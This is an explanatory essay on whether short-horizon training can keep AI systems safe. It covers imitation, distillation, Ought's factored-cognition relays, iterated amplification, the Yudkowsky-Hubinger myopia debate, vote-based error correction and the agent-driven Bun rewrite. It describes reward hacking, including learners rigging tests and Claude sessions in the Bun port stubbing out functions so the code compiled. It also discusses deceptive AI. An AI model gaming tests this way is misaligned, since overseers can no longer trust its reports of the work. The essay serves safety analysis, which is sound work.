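Suppose an expert rigs the tests in 5% of runs, and rigged runs always pass while honest runs pass 30% of the time. Rigged runs then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or 15%, of the runs that pass. If a learner imitates the passing runs, produces its own in the same proportions, and keeps only those that pass, the rigged share rises to 37%. A third round raises it to 66%. Repeatedly imitating one's own successes is therefore a slow form of outcome-based reinforcement learning, with the same long-horizon incentive. A developer who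 wants the safety of a short horizon has to choose recordings by the quality of the work.

Dropping the outcome filter may also improve performance. *From Patches to Trajectories* points out that filtering by outcome doesn't show which steps were useful. Its method selects for useful steps and short runs. Models trained on 1,800 recordings chosen this way solved up to 10.8 percentage points more problems than models trained by outcome-filtered imitation, at about 15% lower running cost. So developers may be able to get good results without the outcome filter if they have another way to tell good steps from bad ones.

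### Doing better than the expert

An imitator can beat its experts by making fewer slips. Imagine an expert who makes 20 decisions in a task and gets each one right 90% of the time. Only 12% of the expert's runs are free of mistakes. A learner that always takes the expert's most common action makes none, provided that the expert's slips vary from run to run. If the expert makes the same mistake every time, the learner copies it. (Several copies of a model can also vote, which works for the same reason.)

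Speed helps as well. A model that works 20 times as fast as the engineer it copied can finish a project that the engineer would have had to abandon, even if none of its decisions are better than the engineer's. It can also use the time it saves to make several attempts. After imitation, the model that Golubev and colleagues trained solved 20.5% of the problems in one attempt and 43.0% in at least one of ten attempts. Extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick a successful one. In the SWE-Gym work, models trained to judge finished runs raised the score from 20.6% to 32.0%. *SWE-Lego*'s 32B model went from 52.6% to 58.8% when it searched over 16 attempts.

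Searching over several attempts reintroduces selection on outcomes, because the judge evaluates how each attempt turned out. An attempt with rigged tests may win if the judge misses the rigging. The pressure toward such cheating is weaker than in outcome training, since choosing among 16 attempts selects much less strongly than thousands of training updates. It stays weak only if the developer doesn't then train the model on the winning attempts, which would add another round of selection.

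Experts also have different strengths. If one engineer writes excellent tests but repairs programs badly, and another repairs programs well but never writes tests, a learner that copies the first engineer's tests and the second's repairs could earn 10 where neither engineer would. The learner would have to recognise when to follow each expert. It could also mix incompatible plans, for instance by using one engineer's database layout with queries written for another's. A learner that conditions on its own earlier steps can avoid this by sticking with the plan it has begun. There is much less evidence for gains from combining experts than for gains from search.

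Copying experts step by step does not teach a model moves that no expert would make and that nobody recognises as good until the end of the task. The model also tends to learn whatever is easy to copy. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* mentions earlier research in which models picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

### The price of long recordings

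The published recordings of software tasks are cheap because models made them. *SWE-smith* stopped each run by its Claude expert after 75 steps or $2, whichever came first. At that limit, 18,000 runs cost at most $36,000, though a developer who keeps only the successful runs still pays for the failures. *SWE-Next* (2026) used two commercial models as experts and allowed them 40 steps. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) imitated 8,209 successful runs and left reinforcement learning for later because of the engineering it requires, so imitation can also save engineering work.

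Human recordings of long work cost far more. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a 40-hour project costs $4,000 to record from scratch, and 18,000 such projects would take 720,000 hours and cost $72 million. A company could avoid most of this expense by recording work its staff are doing anyway, but it would still need their consent and a great many projects.

Longer recordings don't make up for having few of them. A three-month project contains thousands of examples of editing a file but perhaps one of choosing a database layout, so a learner sees the decisions with the longest consequences least often. In Foster and colleagues' bound, $n$ also counts recordings, not steps. With 100 recordings instead of 10,000, the bound for a million candidates allows a shortfall of 58 points, which guarantees little.

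DAgger makes the shortage worse when the expert is a person. Labelling every turn takes about as much of a person's time as the rating that MONA requires, and the expert has to understand situations created by the learner's mistakes. A model can do the labelling at low cost, but then the developer needs a model that already has the skill.

### Teachers that learned from outcomes

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own runs. The penalty at each token is the natural log of the student's probability minus the natural log of the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero.

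In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, a student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier words. The teacher thus assigns credit to particular decisions without waiting for the result.

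On-policy distillation can be entirely myopic. Thinking Machines Lab set the discount factor to 0, so the student optimises only the next token, and found that higher values did not improve performance in practice. The method still does well on a competition maths test, according to figures the lab cites from the developers of the Qwen3 models. A small model scored 55.0% after imitating recorded answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised processor running for an hour). On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.

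The teachers in this comparison had already been through outcome training, so it does not show that a long horizon is unnecessary. In Thinking Machines Lab's own replication, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, whose post-training included reinforcement learning, and the student started from that model's base version. The student was recovering a skill that a network of the same size had already learned, which is close to the favourable case in the theory, where the expert is among the learner's candidate policies.

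The compute saved depends on how many students share a teacher. If the teacher's own reinforcement learning also took 17,920 GPU hours, training the teacher and one student would take 19,720 GPU hours, more than training the student directly on outcomes. With ten students, the total would be 35,920 GPU hours, compared with 179,200 for training all ten directly on outcomes. In *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD*, Fu, Huang and colleagues point to public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as signs of a shift towards supervising models on their own runs, which they describe as a complement to reinforcement learning.

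The maths results come from single answers, however long, and may not carry over to tasks with many turns. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, describes the per-token penalty as surprisingly brittle on long tasks. On software problems, DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points. A likely reason is that the penalty only covers actions the student tries. If the student never reads the error log, the teacher never grades that action, whereas a DAgger teacher would give it as the correct next step.

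A distilled student also inherits whatever its teacher learned from outcomes. Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation penalty "unhackable", in the sense that a low penalty always means behaviour the teacher finds likely. If the teacher learned to rig tests, the student lowers its penalty by rigging tests too. The student then carries out a plan that came from long-horizon training, even though its own training has a horizon of one token.

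A company whose model is behind the leaders may lose very little capability from short-horizon training if it can copy a stronger model. The company with the strongest model has no better model to copy. It can train on recordings of people, which are scarce for long projects, or on its own model's successes, which is outcome training again.

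## Does long research or engineering work divide into short, self-contained tasks?

Recordings of three-month projects are scarce, but a developer can buy thousands of recordings of people doing ten-minute tasks. If every long project were just many ten-minute tasks, the developer could train its model on these recordings alone, without a long training horizon. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that thinking divides up in this way. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes the idea as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought began testing it with human volunteers in 2018.

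A task is self-contained if someone can complete it without knowing anything about the larger task it belongs to. For example, a person should be able to solve a self-contained part of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork requires much less separation, since the people who design a car's steering know that they are working on a car. A short task isn't always self-contained. Fixing the last bug in a program may take five minutes, but only for someone who already knows the program.

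### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a training method called iterated amplification that depends on long work being divisible into short, self-contained tasks. The developer starts with a model that imitates a person working for ten minutes. In the amplification step, a person gets ten minutes to answer a harder question and may put, say, five smaller questions to copies of the model. In the distillation step, a new model learns to produce directly the answers that the person and the copies reach together. The developer then repeats both steps with the new model.

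If $T_n$ is the amount of divided work behind one answer after $n$ rounds, in minutes, then $T_{n+1} = 10 + 5T_n$.

| Rounds | Work behind one answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 26 hours |
| 4 | 130 hours |
| 5 | 651 hours, or about 16 working weeks |

Nobody in this process works for more than ten minutes at a time, and the training never uses what happens after an answer. The hope is that a model that imitates ten minutes of honest human work will be fairly trustworthy, and that combinations of such models will be too. It is an open question whether 130 hours of work split into ten-minute pieces can achieve as much as one person working for 130 hours. Distillation can also lose some capability, because the new model has to match the group's answers in less time.

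The idealised version, without distillation, is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can get help from further copies in the same way.

### Ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve Project Euler problems in relay. These puzzles need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then a new player took over. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the Project Euler website can check. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

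The 98 people who signed up took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. The average problem got only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 got fewer than five turns. A lone programmer would also have failed to finish many of the problems in that time.

In one relay, three players built on each other's work and got the right answer. Another took 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as wrong. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. The program had grown too large for any player to understand in ten minutes, so no one found the mistake.

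One player later described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which takes about ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the full problem. Players also started to mark which notes the next person could skip, and some spent whole turns tidying the document.

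Tidying the notes matters because reading time limits how much work a relay can do. Suppose turns last 10 minutes, the first player has nothing to read, and each later player needs one more minute for reading than the player before. The first ten players then do 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 minutes of useful work, and the eleventh spends the entire turn reading. A problem that needs an hour of work will never be finished, however many players join. With turns of $t$ minutes the limit is $t(t+1)/2$, so 20-minute turns allow 210 useful minutes and 40-minute turns allow 820. Doubling the length of a turn nearly quadruples the size of the largest problem the relay can solve. Besides lengthening turns, the only way past the limit is to shorten the notes without losing what later players will need.

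Ought thought its relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least with inexperienced players, but it had not compared the two rigorously. Some of the players could not have solved these problems alone, so a failure might have had nothing to do with dividing the work. Most players were also strangers who took few turns, and players needed several turns to learn that helping the next player was more useful than making as much progress as possible.

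In a parallel series of experiments, Ought split reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, into trees of sub-questions. Each participant saw only one question or sub-question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours of divided work, or at least 6 to 24 times as long. Participants solved only a few of them in the one-hour sessions, though Ought was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. Overall, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the idea.

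A slowdown of 6 to 24 times would ruin a company that paid people by the hour. It matters less if the workers are copies of a model that costs a few cents per task, and language models also read a page of notes in seconds. The relay's hard limit is more worrying, because once reading takes up the whole turn, spending more money doesn't help.

### Crowds and complex projects

Crowdsourcing researchers have tried for years to divide complex work into small paid tasks that many strangers do online. The workers usually know roughly what the project is, so this is an easier test than Ought's.

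In *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Towne and colleagues (2014) built CrowdCode, a website that hands out programming work in tasks of a few minutes each. A worker sees one function (a named piece of a program that turns inputs into an output) or one test, and can ask for another function to be written without knowing who will write it. Twelve workers completed 265 tasks in 14.25 hours of combined work, about three minutes per task. They produced 480 lines of code in 16 functions, along with 61 tests.

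So programming does divide into short tasks, at least on this scale, but CrowdCode left out much of what makes it hard. Its tasks were self-contained because of two restrictions. The client decided beforehand which functions the library should offer and what form the data should take, so workers did no design. Each function also had to be fully described by its outputs for given inputs, which rules out code that changes shared data or draws anything on a screen.

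Larger tasks for experts worked too. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) hired designers, researchers and programmers online and gave each a block of work lasting hours, with a stated input and output. For example, a designer turns a sketch into a mock-up, a researcher lists its usability problems, and a programmer builds a prototype. Teams with a set sequence of blocks needed about half the working time of teams that had the same software but organised themselves. The experiment had only six teams. The product was a small web application of a familiar kind, so somebody could plan a sensible sequence before the work began. The workers also shared a chat window and a timeline of the whole project, so their tasks were short but not self-contained.

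Some of the same researchers later became more sceptical. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that workflows, set sequences of tasks like those the flash teams followed, constrain complex work. *Crowdsourcing Team Formation With Worker-Centered Modeling* cites Retelny's research as finding that rigid structures stifle initiative and stop workers from changing their approach when the task calls for it. In a talk, Bernstein (2017) said that the source of crowdsourcing's leverage also prevents it from achieving complex and open-ended results. He proposed organising crowds like companies, with roles that can change during the work.

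Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) likewise argue in *Huddler* that workflows are enough for simple tasks but that complex goals need teams whose members know one another. That familiarity is context nobody has written down, so if this is right, dividing the work into self-contained tasks loses some of what makes a team effective.

This evidence counts against workflows fixed in advance. Under the factored cognition hypothesis, workers can decide how to divide the work as they go, and CrowdCode does some of this by creating new tasks whenever a function changes. *Adaptive Crowd Algorithms for Open-Ended Problems*, a dissertation, goes further by having workers see part of a problem, propose partial solutions and test them until the goal is met.

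But crowds have done badly when left to divide the work themselves. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes, describes an experiment in which workers could either do a task or split it for others. In most cases an unsupervised crowd produced unsuitable plans or no useful result. Workers who had lost track of the project sometimes listed the original task as one of its own subtasks, creating a loop. The method worked occasionally, when the workers shared an idea of how to split the job and someone keen joined early. In iterated amplification every unit has to split questions well, so this experiment is a closer test of the hypothesis than any of the successes. The workers had no training in splitting tasks, though, and a model could get a great deal of it.

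### What resists division

Much of what experienced workers know is tacit, meaning they use it without being able to state it. An engineer may ignore a slow test result on Tuesdays because a backup runs then. If she hands the testing to a stranger, she probably won't mention the backup, because it doesn't occur to her that the stranger might not know about it. Organisational researchers call this the curse of knowledge, and work collected by Stanford HCI, which studies how people use computers, suggests that it is worse between specialists in different fields. Longer instructions fill only the gaps that the writer notices.

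Debugging divides well when somebody can say what the program's data should look like at each stage. If a program passes data through 16 functions in sequence, a worker can check the middle stage, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on, finding the bad function in four small checks. In the 41-player relay, nobody had written down what the intermediate results should be, so each player had to understand the whole program first. LaToza and colleagues first tried to spread each debugging job over several functions, but other workers kept changing those functions during the search, which made it hard to tell whether anyone had found the bug. They eventually allowed only one task at a time on each function.

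They also found that nobody can list all of a program's functions before the work starts, because writing one reveals the need for others. CrowdCode can handle small changes to the plan. When a worker adds an input to a function that eight others call, the site creates eight tasks to update the callers. But a test in week three might show that customers don't have the data the program needs. The remaining tasks would then be pointless, and a worker who sees only one function couldn't tell, because each task would still be well defined.

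Pieces that are each correct can still fail when combined. Suppose one function returns a delay in seconds and another takes it in milliseconds. Both match their descriptions and pass their tests, but the combined program waits only a thousandth as long as it should. To catch the error, someone has to look at both functions together. A project with 16 parts has 120 pairs that might conflict, though most pairs never interact.

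Researchers have to choose a problem before they can divide it into tasks. A tree of workers, each doing a short task, could list 200 possible research questions and rate each for cost and novelty. The choice would still depend on how someone weighed the ratings, and on whether the list included an important question that makes sense only to a person who has watched several related projects fail.

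### One research project, part by part

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a cheap soil sensor can replace laboratory tests for nitrogen. One scientist would need six weeks, or 240 hours, to find out. The hours below are invented, but the proportions are plausible for such a study.

| Part of the project | Hours | Does it divide into short, self-contained tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 10 | Hardly, since it depends on what farmers need and what the laboratory can do |
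| Read and summarise 150 papers | 50 | Yes, at 20 minutes per paper |
| Design the trial | 20 | Partly: calculating the sample size divides off, choosing the fields doesn't |
| Collect and test 300 soil samples | 90 | Yes, at 18 minutes per sample |
| Clean the data and write the analysis code | 30 | Mostly, once someone has fixed the data format |
| Explain an odd result and change the plan | 25 | Hardly |
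| Write the paper | 15 | Partly: the methods divide off, the argument doesn't |

About 71% of the project's 240 hours of labour divide readily into short, self-contained tasks. Another 15% divide in part, and 15% hardly divide at all. If dividing the work doubled the labour needed for the readily divisible part, the project would take 410 hours, which a laboratory with cheap AI workers might accept.

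However, the remaining hours matter more than their share of the total suggests. The sensor turns out to read too high in some fields. To find out why, someone has to remember that those fields had clay soil and that it rained before the sampling, two facts from different parts of the project. If nobody connects them, the laboratory publishes a wrong result, and the 170 hours of work that divided well are mostly wasted.

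Splitting up the parts that do divide can also lose information without anyone noticing. One of the 150 papers may mention in passing that similar sensors drift in wet clay. The worker who summarises it has to record accuracy figures on a form, so leaves out the remark. A scientist who had read all 150 papers might have forgotten the remark, but could have remembered it when the odd result appeared.

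### Work whose results nobody will see in time

The comparisons so far are between divided work and either one worker who stays with the project throughout or a model that learns from how such projects turn out. Ought pointed out that for some of the most important work, the second alternative isn't available. A model that forecasts events 30 years ahead can't be trained on the results, because they won't arrive in time. The same goes for much policy advice. Ought described gathering outcome data for long-range work as somewhere between expensive and impossible.

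Ought proposed process-based systems, in which people can understand how the task divides and supervise the reasoning steps directly, as an alternative to outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole on final results. For a 30-year forecast, the steps might be to find comparable past cases, check how reliable each source is, list what could make this case different, and combine the estimates. People can judge each step now, so they can trust the forecast because its reasoning is sound, rather than because earlier 30-year forecasts by the same system came true.

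Ought's argument therefore depends on factored cognition, which means dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Without that division, there are no steps to supervise. The argument also assumes that checking steps one by one catches bad reasoning. Ought had tested this in an earlier experiment with short arguments about film reviews, showing each participant one step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the arguments for false claims by spotting an implausible step. That is a modest result for such short arguments, and a long forecast has many more places where a step could be plausible but wrong.

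Developers could also train a forecaster on next month's outcomes and hope that the skill carries over to distant ones. This would probably help with general habits, such as avoiding overconfidence, but it would help less with questions where the next month is very different from the next 30 years.

Ought conceded that where outcomes are available, training the whole system on them can almost always beat a system of separately meaningful parts, at least on the measure being trained. Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them. One reader of Ought's argument therefore doubted that its approach would survive commercial pressure, but thought modular systems might win because their parts can be shared. A robotics company that buys a general-purpose vision component, for instance, splits the cost of training it with every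 other buyer. So dividing work probably reduces capability most where results are quick and easy to measure, and least where nobody can measure them.

### Does division only move the foresight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that if a large group of short-sighted workers completed a far-sighted project, the group itself would be far-sighted.

He was answering *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, in which Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), proposed building AI systems that care only about their next action and so have no reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger thought such a system could still do long-range work if its goal was to produce whatever action a trusted far-sighted process, such as HCH, would produce.

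Yudkowsky replied with the example of designing a tiny machine that has to work for hours or days after it is built. A good design accounts for what the machine will do later. A computer can plan even though its transistors contain no model of the future, and he thought the short-sightedness of HCH's parts mattered just as little. Another participant restated this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans reliably bring about particular distant effects, something in the AI must have reasoned about distant effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this version.

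There is a good argument for the law. Suppose you want to reach a shop and one of two roads may be closed. A plan that always gets you there must use whichever road is open, so you have to take the closure into account, either when you make the plan or on the way. A long project has hundreds of possible obstacles like this.

Hubinger accepted the law but said it didn't apply to his proposal, because he wasn't proposing an assembly. He proposed one system that reasons about distant consequences as well as any other planner, but only to work out which action HCH would take. He calls it myopic because its goal concerns only its own action, not the action's effects. He would train it to copy HCH because HCH is far too large to run. With five sub-questions per question and ten levels of sub-questions, a single answer takes 12.2 million ten-minute tasks, or about two million hours.

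A third participant, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, said that an accurate copy would include any deception in the original, while a copy too inaccurate to deceive would probably have lost the planning ability too, because both come from reasoning about consequences. Hubinger answered that he would copy only something that doesn't deceive. He admitted that copying HCH probably wouldn't give a system capable enough for the hardest tasks and that he would need a more powerful goal of the same kind. Yudkowsky thought that real copies would be imperfect and would fail when combined on a large scale.

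Neither convinced the other about safety, but they agreed that successful long-range plans need long-range reasoning somewhere. The crowd experiments fit this. CrowdCode's client supplied the design, and whoever wrote the sequence for a flash team supplied the order of the work. In the relay nobody had that job, and the players who helped their successors most did a little planning in their ten minutes. A developer who gives every model only short tasks must therefore get the planning from a person, which takes that person's time, or from a model trained with a longer horizon, which brings back some of the risk. Planning might itself divide into short tasks, as the factored cognition hypothesis requires, but the crowds who split their own work are the most discouraging evidence on that so far.

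## How well do teams of AI agents perform when a project is divided among them?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, usually got sums like (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1 wrong when it had to answer immediately, but did much better when it wrote out one operation at a time. EleutherAI, an open research group, used such sums for an early test of factored cognition on a language model. The group showed GPT-3 ten solved examples, either with every step or with only the answer, and then gave it new sums with up to three levels of nesting. The table shows the percentage GPT-3 got right and how often its written steps were too garbled to follow.

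| Levels of nesting | Right, step by step | Right, answer only | Garbled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 46.3 |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly because one wrong step usually made the final answer wrong. In this test, one copy of the model wrote all the steps. A second test was closer to a team, with some calls to the model splitting a calculation into smaller ones and other calls combining the results. This approach scored 22% at the first level and 0.9% at the third, compared with 2.8% and 0% for direct answers.

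Dividing the work did not help with multiple-choice word problems. GPT-3 never scored above 22.5%, and guessing would have scored 20%. The researchers suspected that the hard part was working out from the words which calculations to do, a step the example solutions left out.

### Correcting errors by voting

Dividing work into steps makes it possible to correct errors one step at a time. Suppose three copies of a model attempt the same step, and each errs 1% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies err, and the chance of that is at most

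$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. A 100-step run then has a 97% chance of being flawless, compared with 37% for one copy, and it costs three times as much. For a run of a million steps, nine voters per step would give a 99% chance.

Copies of one model don't make mistakes independently, though, because they had the same training and read the same instructions. If every copy makes the same mistake on one step in 1,000, extra voters can't fix those steps, so a 100-step run has at most a 90% chance of being flawless and a 1,000-step run at most 37%. The function that returns a delay in seconds to a program expecting milliseconds is a mistake of this kind, since all the voters may assume the same wrong unit if the instructions leave it out.

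Voting also lowers accuracy on steps that most copies get wrong. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ discs takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. Earlier research found that leading models could write out a full solution for five or six discs, but almost never for more.

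Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. They gave it the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returned the next move and the new position. They kept collecting answers until one was ahead of every other by $k$ votes, rather than using a fixed number of voters.

If there is only one wrong answer and each vote is right with probability $p$, it is easy to work out how often the right answer wins. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original had exactly $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped version is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

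$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times longer needs only slightly more votes per step. The table applies the paper's formulas to a 20-disc puzzle, with a target of at least a 95% chance of a flawless run.

| How often one vote is right | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
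| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 80% | 13 | 22 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

A less accurate worker can therefore reach the same reliability if the developer pays for more votes, but the price rises steeply as accuracy falls toward 50%.

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. It made an error on very roughly one move in 1,000, so they required a lead of three votes. The run solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million calls to the model. They estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more, because a stronger model's higher price outweighs the savings from needing fewer votes.

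The calculated cost of the run rises if each worker makes more than one move at a time. Two votes count as agreeing only if every move in them matches, and such agreement becomes rare in long sequences. With a 1% error rate per move, giving each worker 1,000 moves would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive as giving each worker one.

Separate calls sometimes made the same error. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, and when the model's reasoning failed, it often formatted its answer wrongly too. The researchers therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than if the errors had been independent. One move took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that the paper prints for that move, the model mistook the bottom disc of a stack for the top one and put another disc on it. It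 recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so these wrong votes were split between two answers.

The puzzle was an easy case for division because every prompt contained a procedure for solving it. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, the worker moves that disc to the next peg clockwise. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. The procedure requires no planning, and a short program could follow it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a known strategy, not whether they can find one.

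The work was also easy to hand over. The next worker needed only a list of 20 discs and the previous move, whereas the notes in Ought's relay experiment grew until reading them took up much of each turn. The researchers could also compare votes exactly. Two good explanations of an odd result in a soil-sensor study would be worded differently, so someone would have to judge whether they agreed.

In a smaller experiment, agents voted on how to split each multiplication problem and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence for factored cognition, though the model has surely seen a well-known procedure for multiplication in its training data.

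### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six sets of test tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each team member could do less work than the single agent.

In one kind of team, a coordinator divided the task, checked the members' work and combined it. In another, the members worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. The table shows the single agent's average score in percent and how much higher or lower each team scored, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

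| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Members working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 0% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9 | −1% | −11% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50% | −70% |

Two other kinds of team, whose members could talk to each other, also did much better than one agent on financial analysis and much worse on crafting. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

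Financial analysis divides well among agents because its parts don't depend on one another. One agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their reports. A single agent had to do this research in sequence and often ran out of turns before it had covered enough.

Crafting is different because each move changes what the next one should be. A lone agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. Only the crafting was worth assigning, because looking up the recipe takes one turn and every member can see the inventory. The team used the rest of its budget on messages.

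Kim and colleagues conclude that a team rarely helps once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room to improve and the coordination overhead stays the same. Their statistical model, which includes this threshold, picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations. But it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well they will do.

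The software result is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from 20 repair problems attempted by eight models, so a lone agent and a coordinated team differ by about three attempts in 160, which is too small a difference to distinguish a 3% loss from no loss. A much-repeated finding from the study is also easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator, but these numbers estimate how much extra work the errors caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a lone agent.

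Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but a developer with cheap computing may be willing to use more of it on a team. Messages made the teams use 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. A developer who accepts the extra computing for the safety of short tasks would lose less performance than the table shows, except on tasks like crafting, where a team adds unnecessary work.

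*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built a web application. Its title refers to a classic book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. The study found that the tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total token use kept rising as the team grew.

### Long projects run as short sessions

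The tasks in these comparisons are small enough for one agent to attempt alone. A project that takes weeks produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so developers usually run it as many short sessions. In each session, the software around the model gives it one job and some written instructions, and the session ends when the job is done. Each session starts with no memory of the others, so anything a later session needs to know must be in the project's files, the notes or the list of remaining jobs. Ought's relay worked the same way, but with people instead of models.

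The best-documented large example is the port of Bun, a popular program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines of code and that the port took 11 days. Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out jobs to many Claude sessions in a loop, and ran up to 64 sessions at once.

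Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then determined how long each piece of data must stay in memory and saved the results in a table for later sessions. Sumner tested the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

Each job took at least four sessions. One wrote the code, two looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, so that the reasoning couldn't persuade them.

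Within about two minutes, the sessions were interfering with one another. One ran a command that set aside everyone's unfinished work, and another ran one that erased changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid such commands. When he later asked for code that would compile (pass Rust's automatic checks so that it can run), some sessions replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. This form of reward hacking needs only one step, and short sessions did not prevent it. It ended after he changed the instructions for the reviewers.

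The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft of the code took about two days. Most of the remaining time went to making the parts work together. The workflow sorted about 16,000 compiler errors in the translated code by part of the program and divided them among 64 sessions. The sessions then worked on the failing tests, and the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

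This stage was easy to divide because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. A session could use one failing test to determine the right behaviour without understanding the rest of Bun. The players in Ought's longest relay had no such checks on the parts of their program.

Sumner knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that did necessary work sat inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the work stopped happening. The code's author and its two reviewers were copies of the same model, so it isn't surprising that they sometimes overlooked the same thing.

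Another fault shows how information gets lost between sessions. One session didn't have the right size for a block of memory, so it used 64 where the original had 2,048. It left a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but none did. This lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit.

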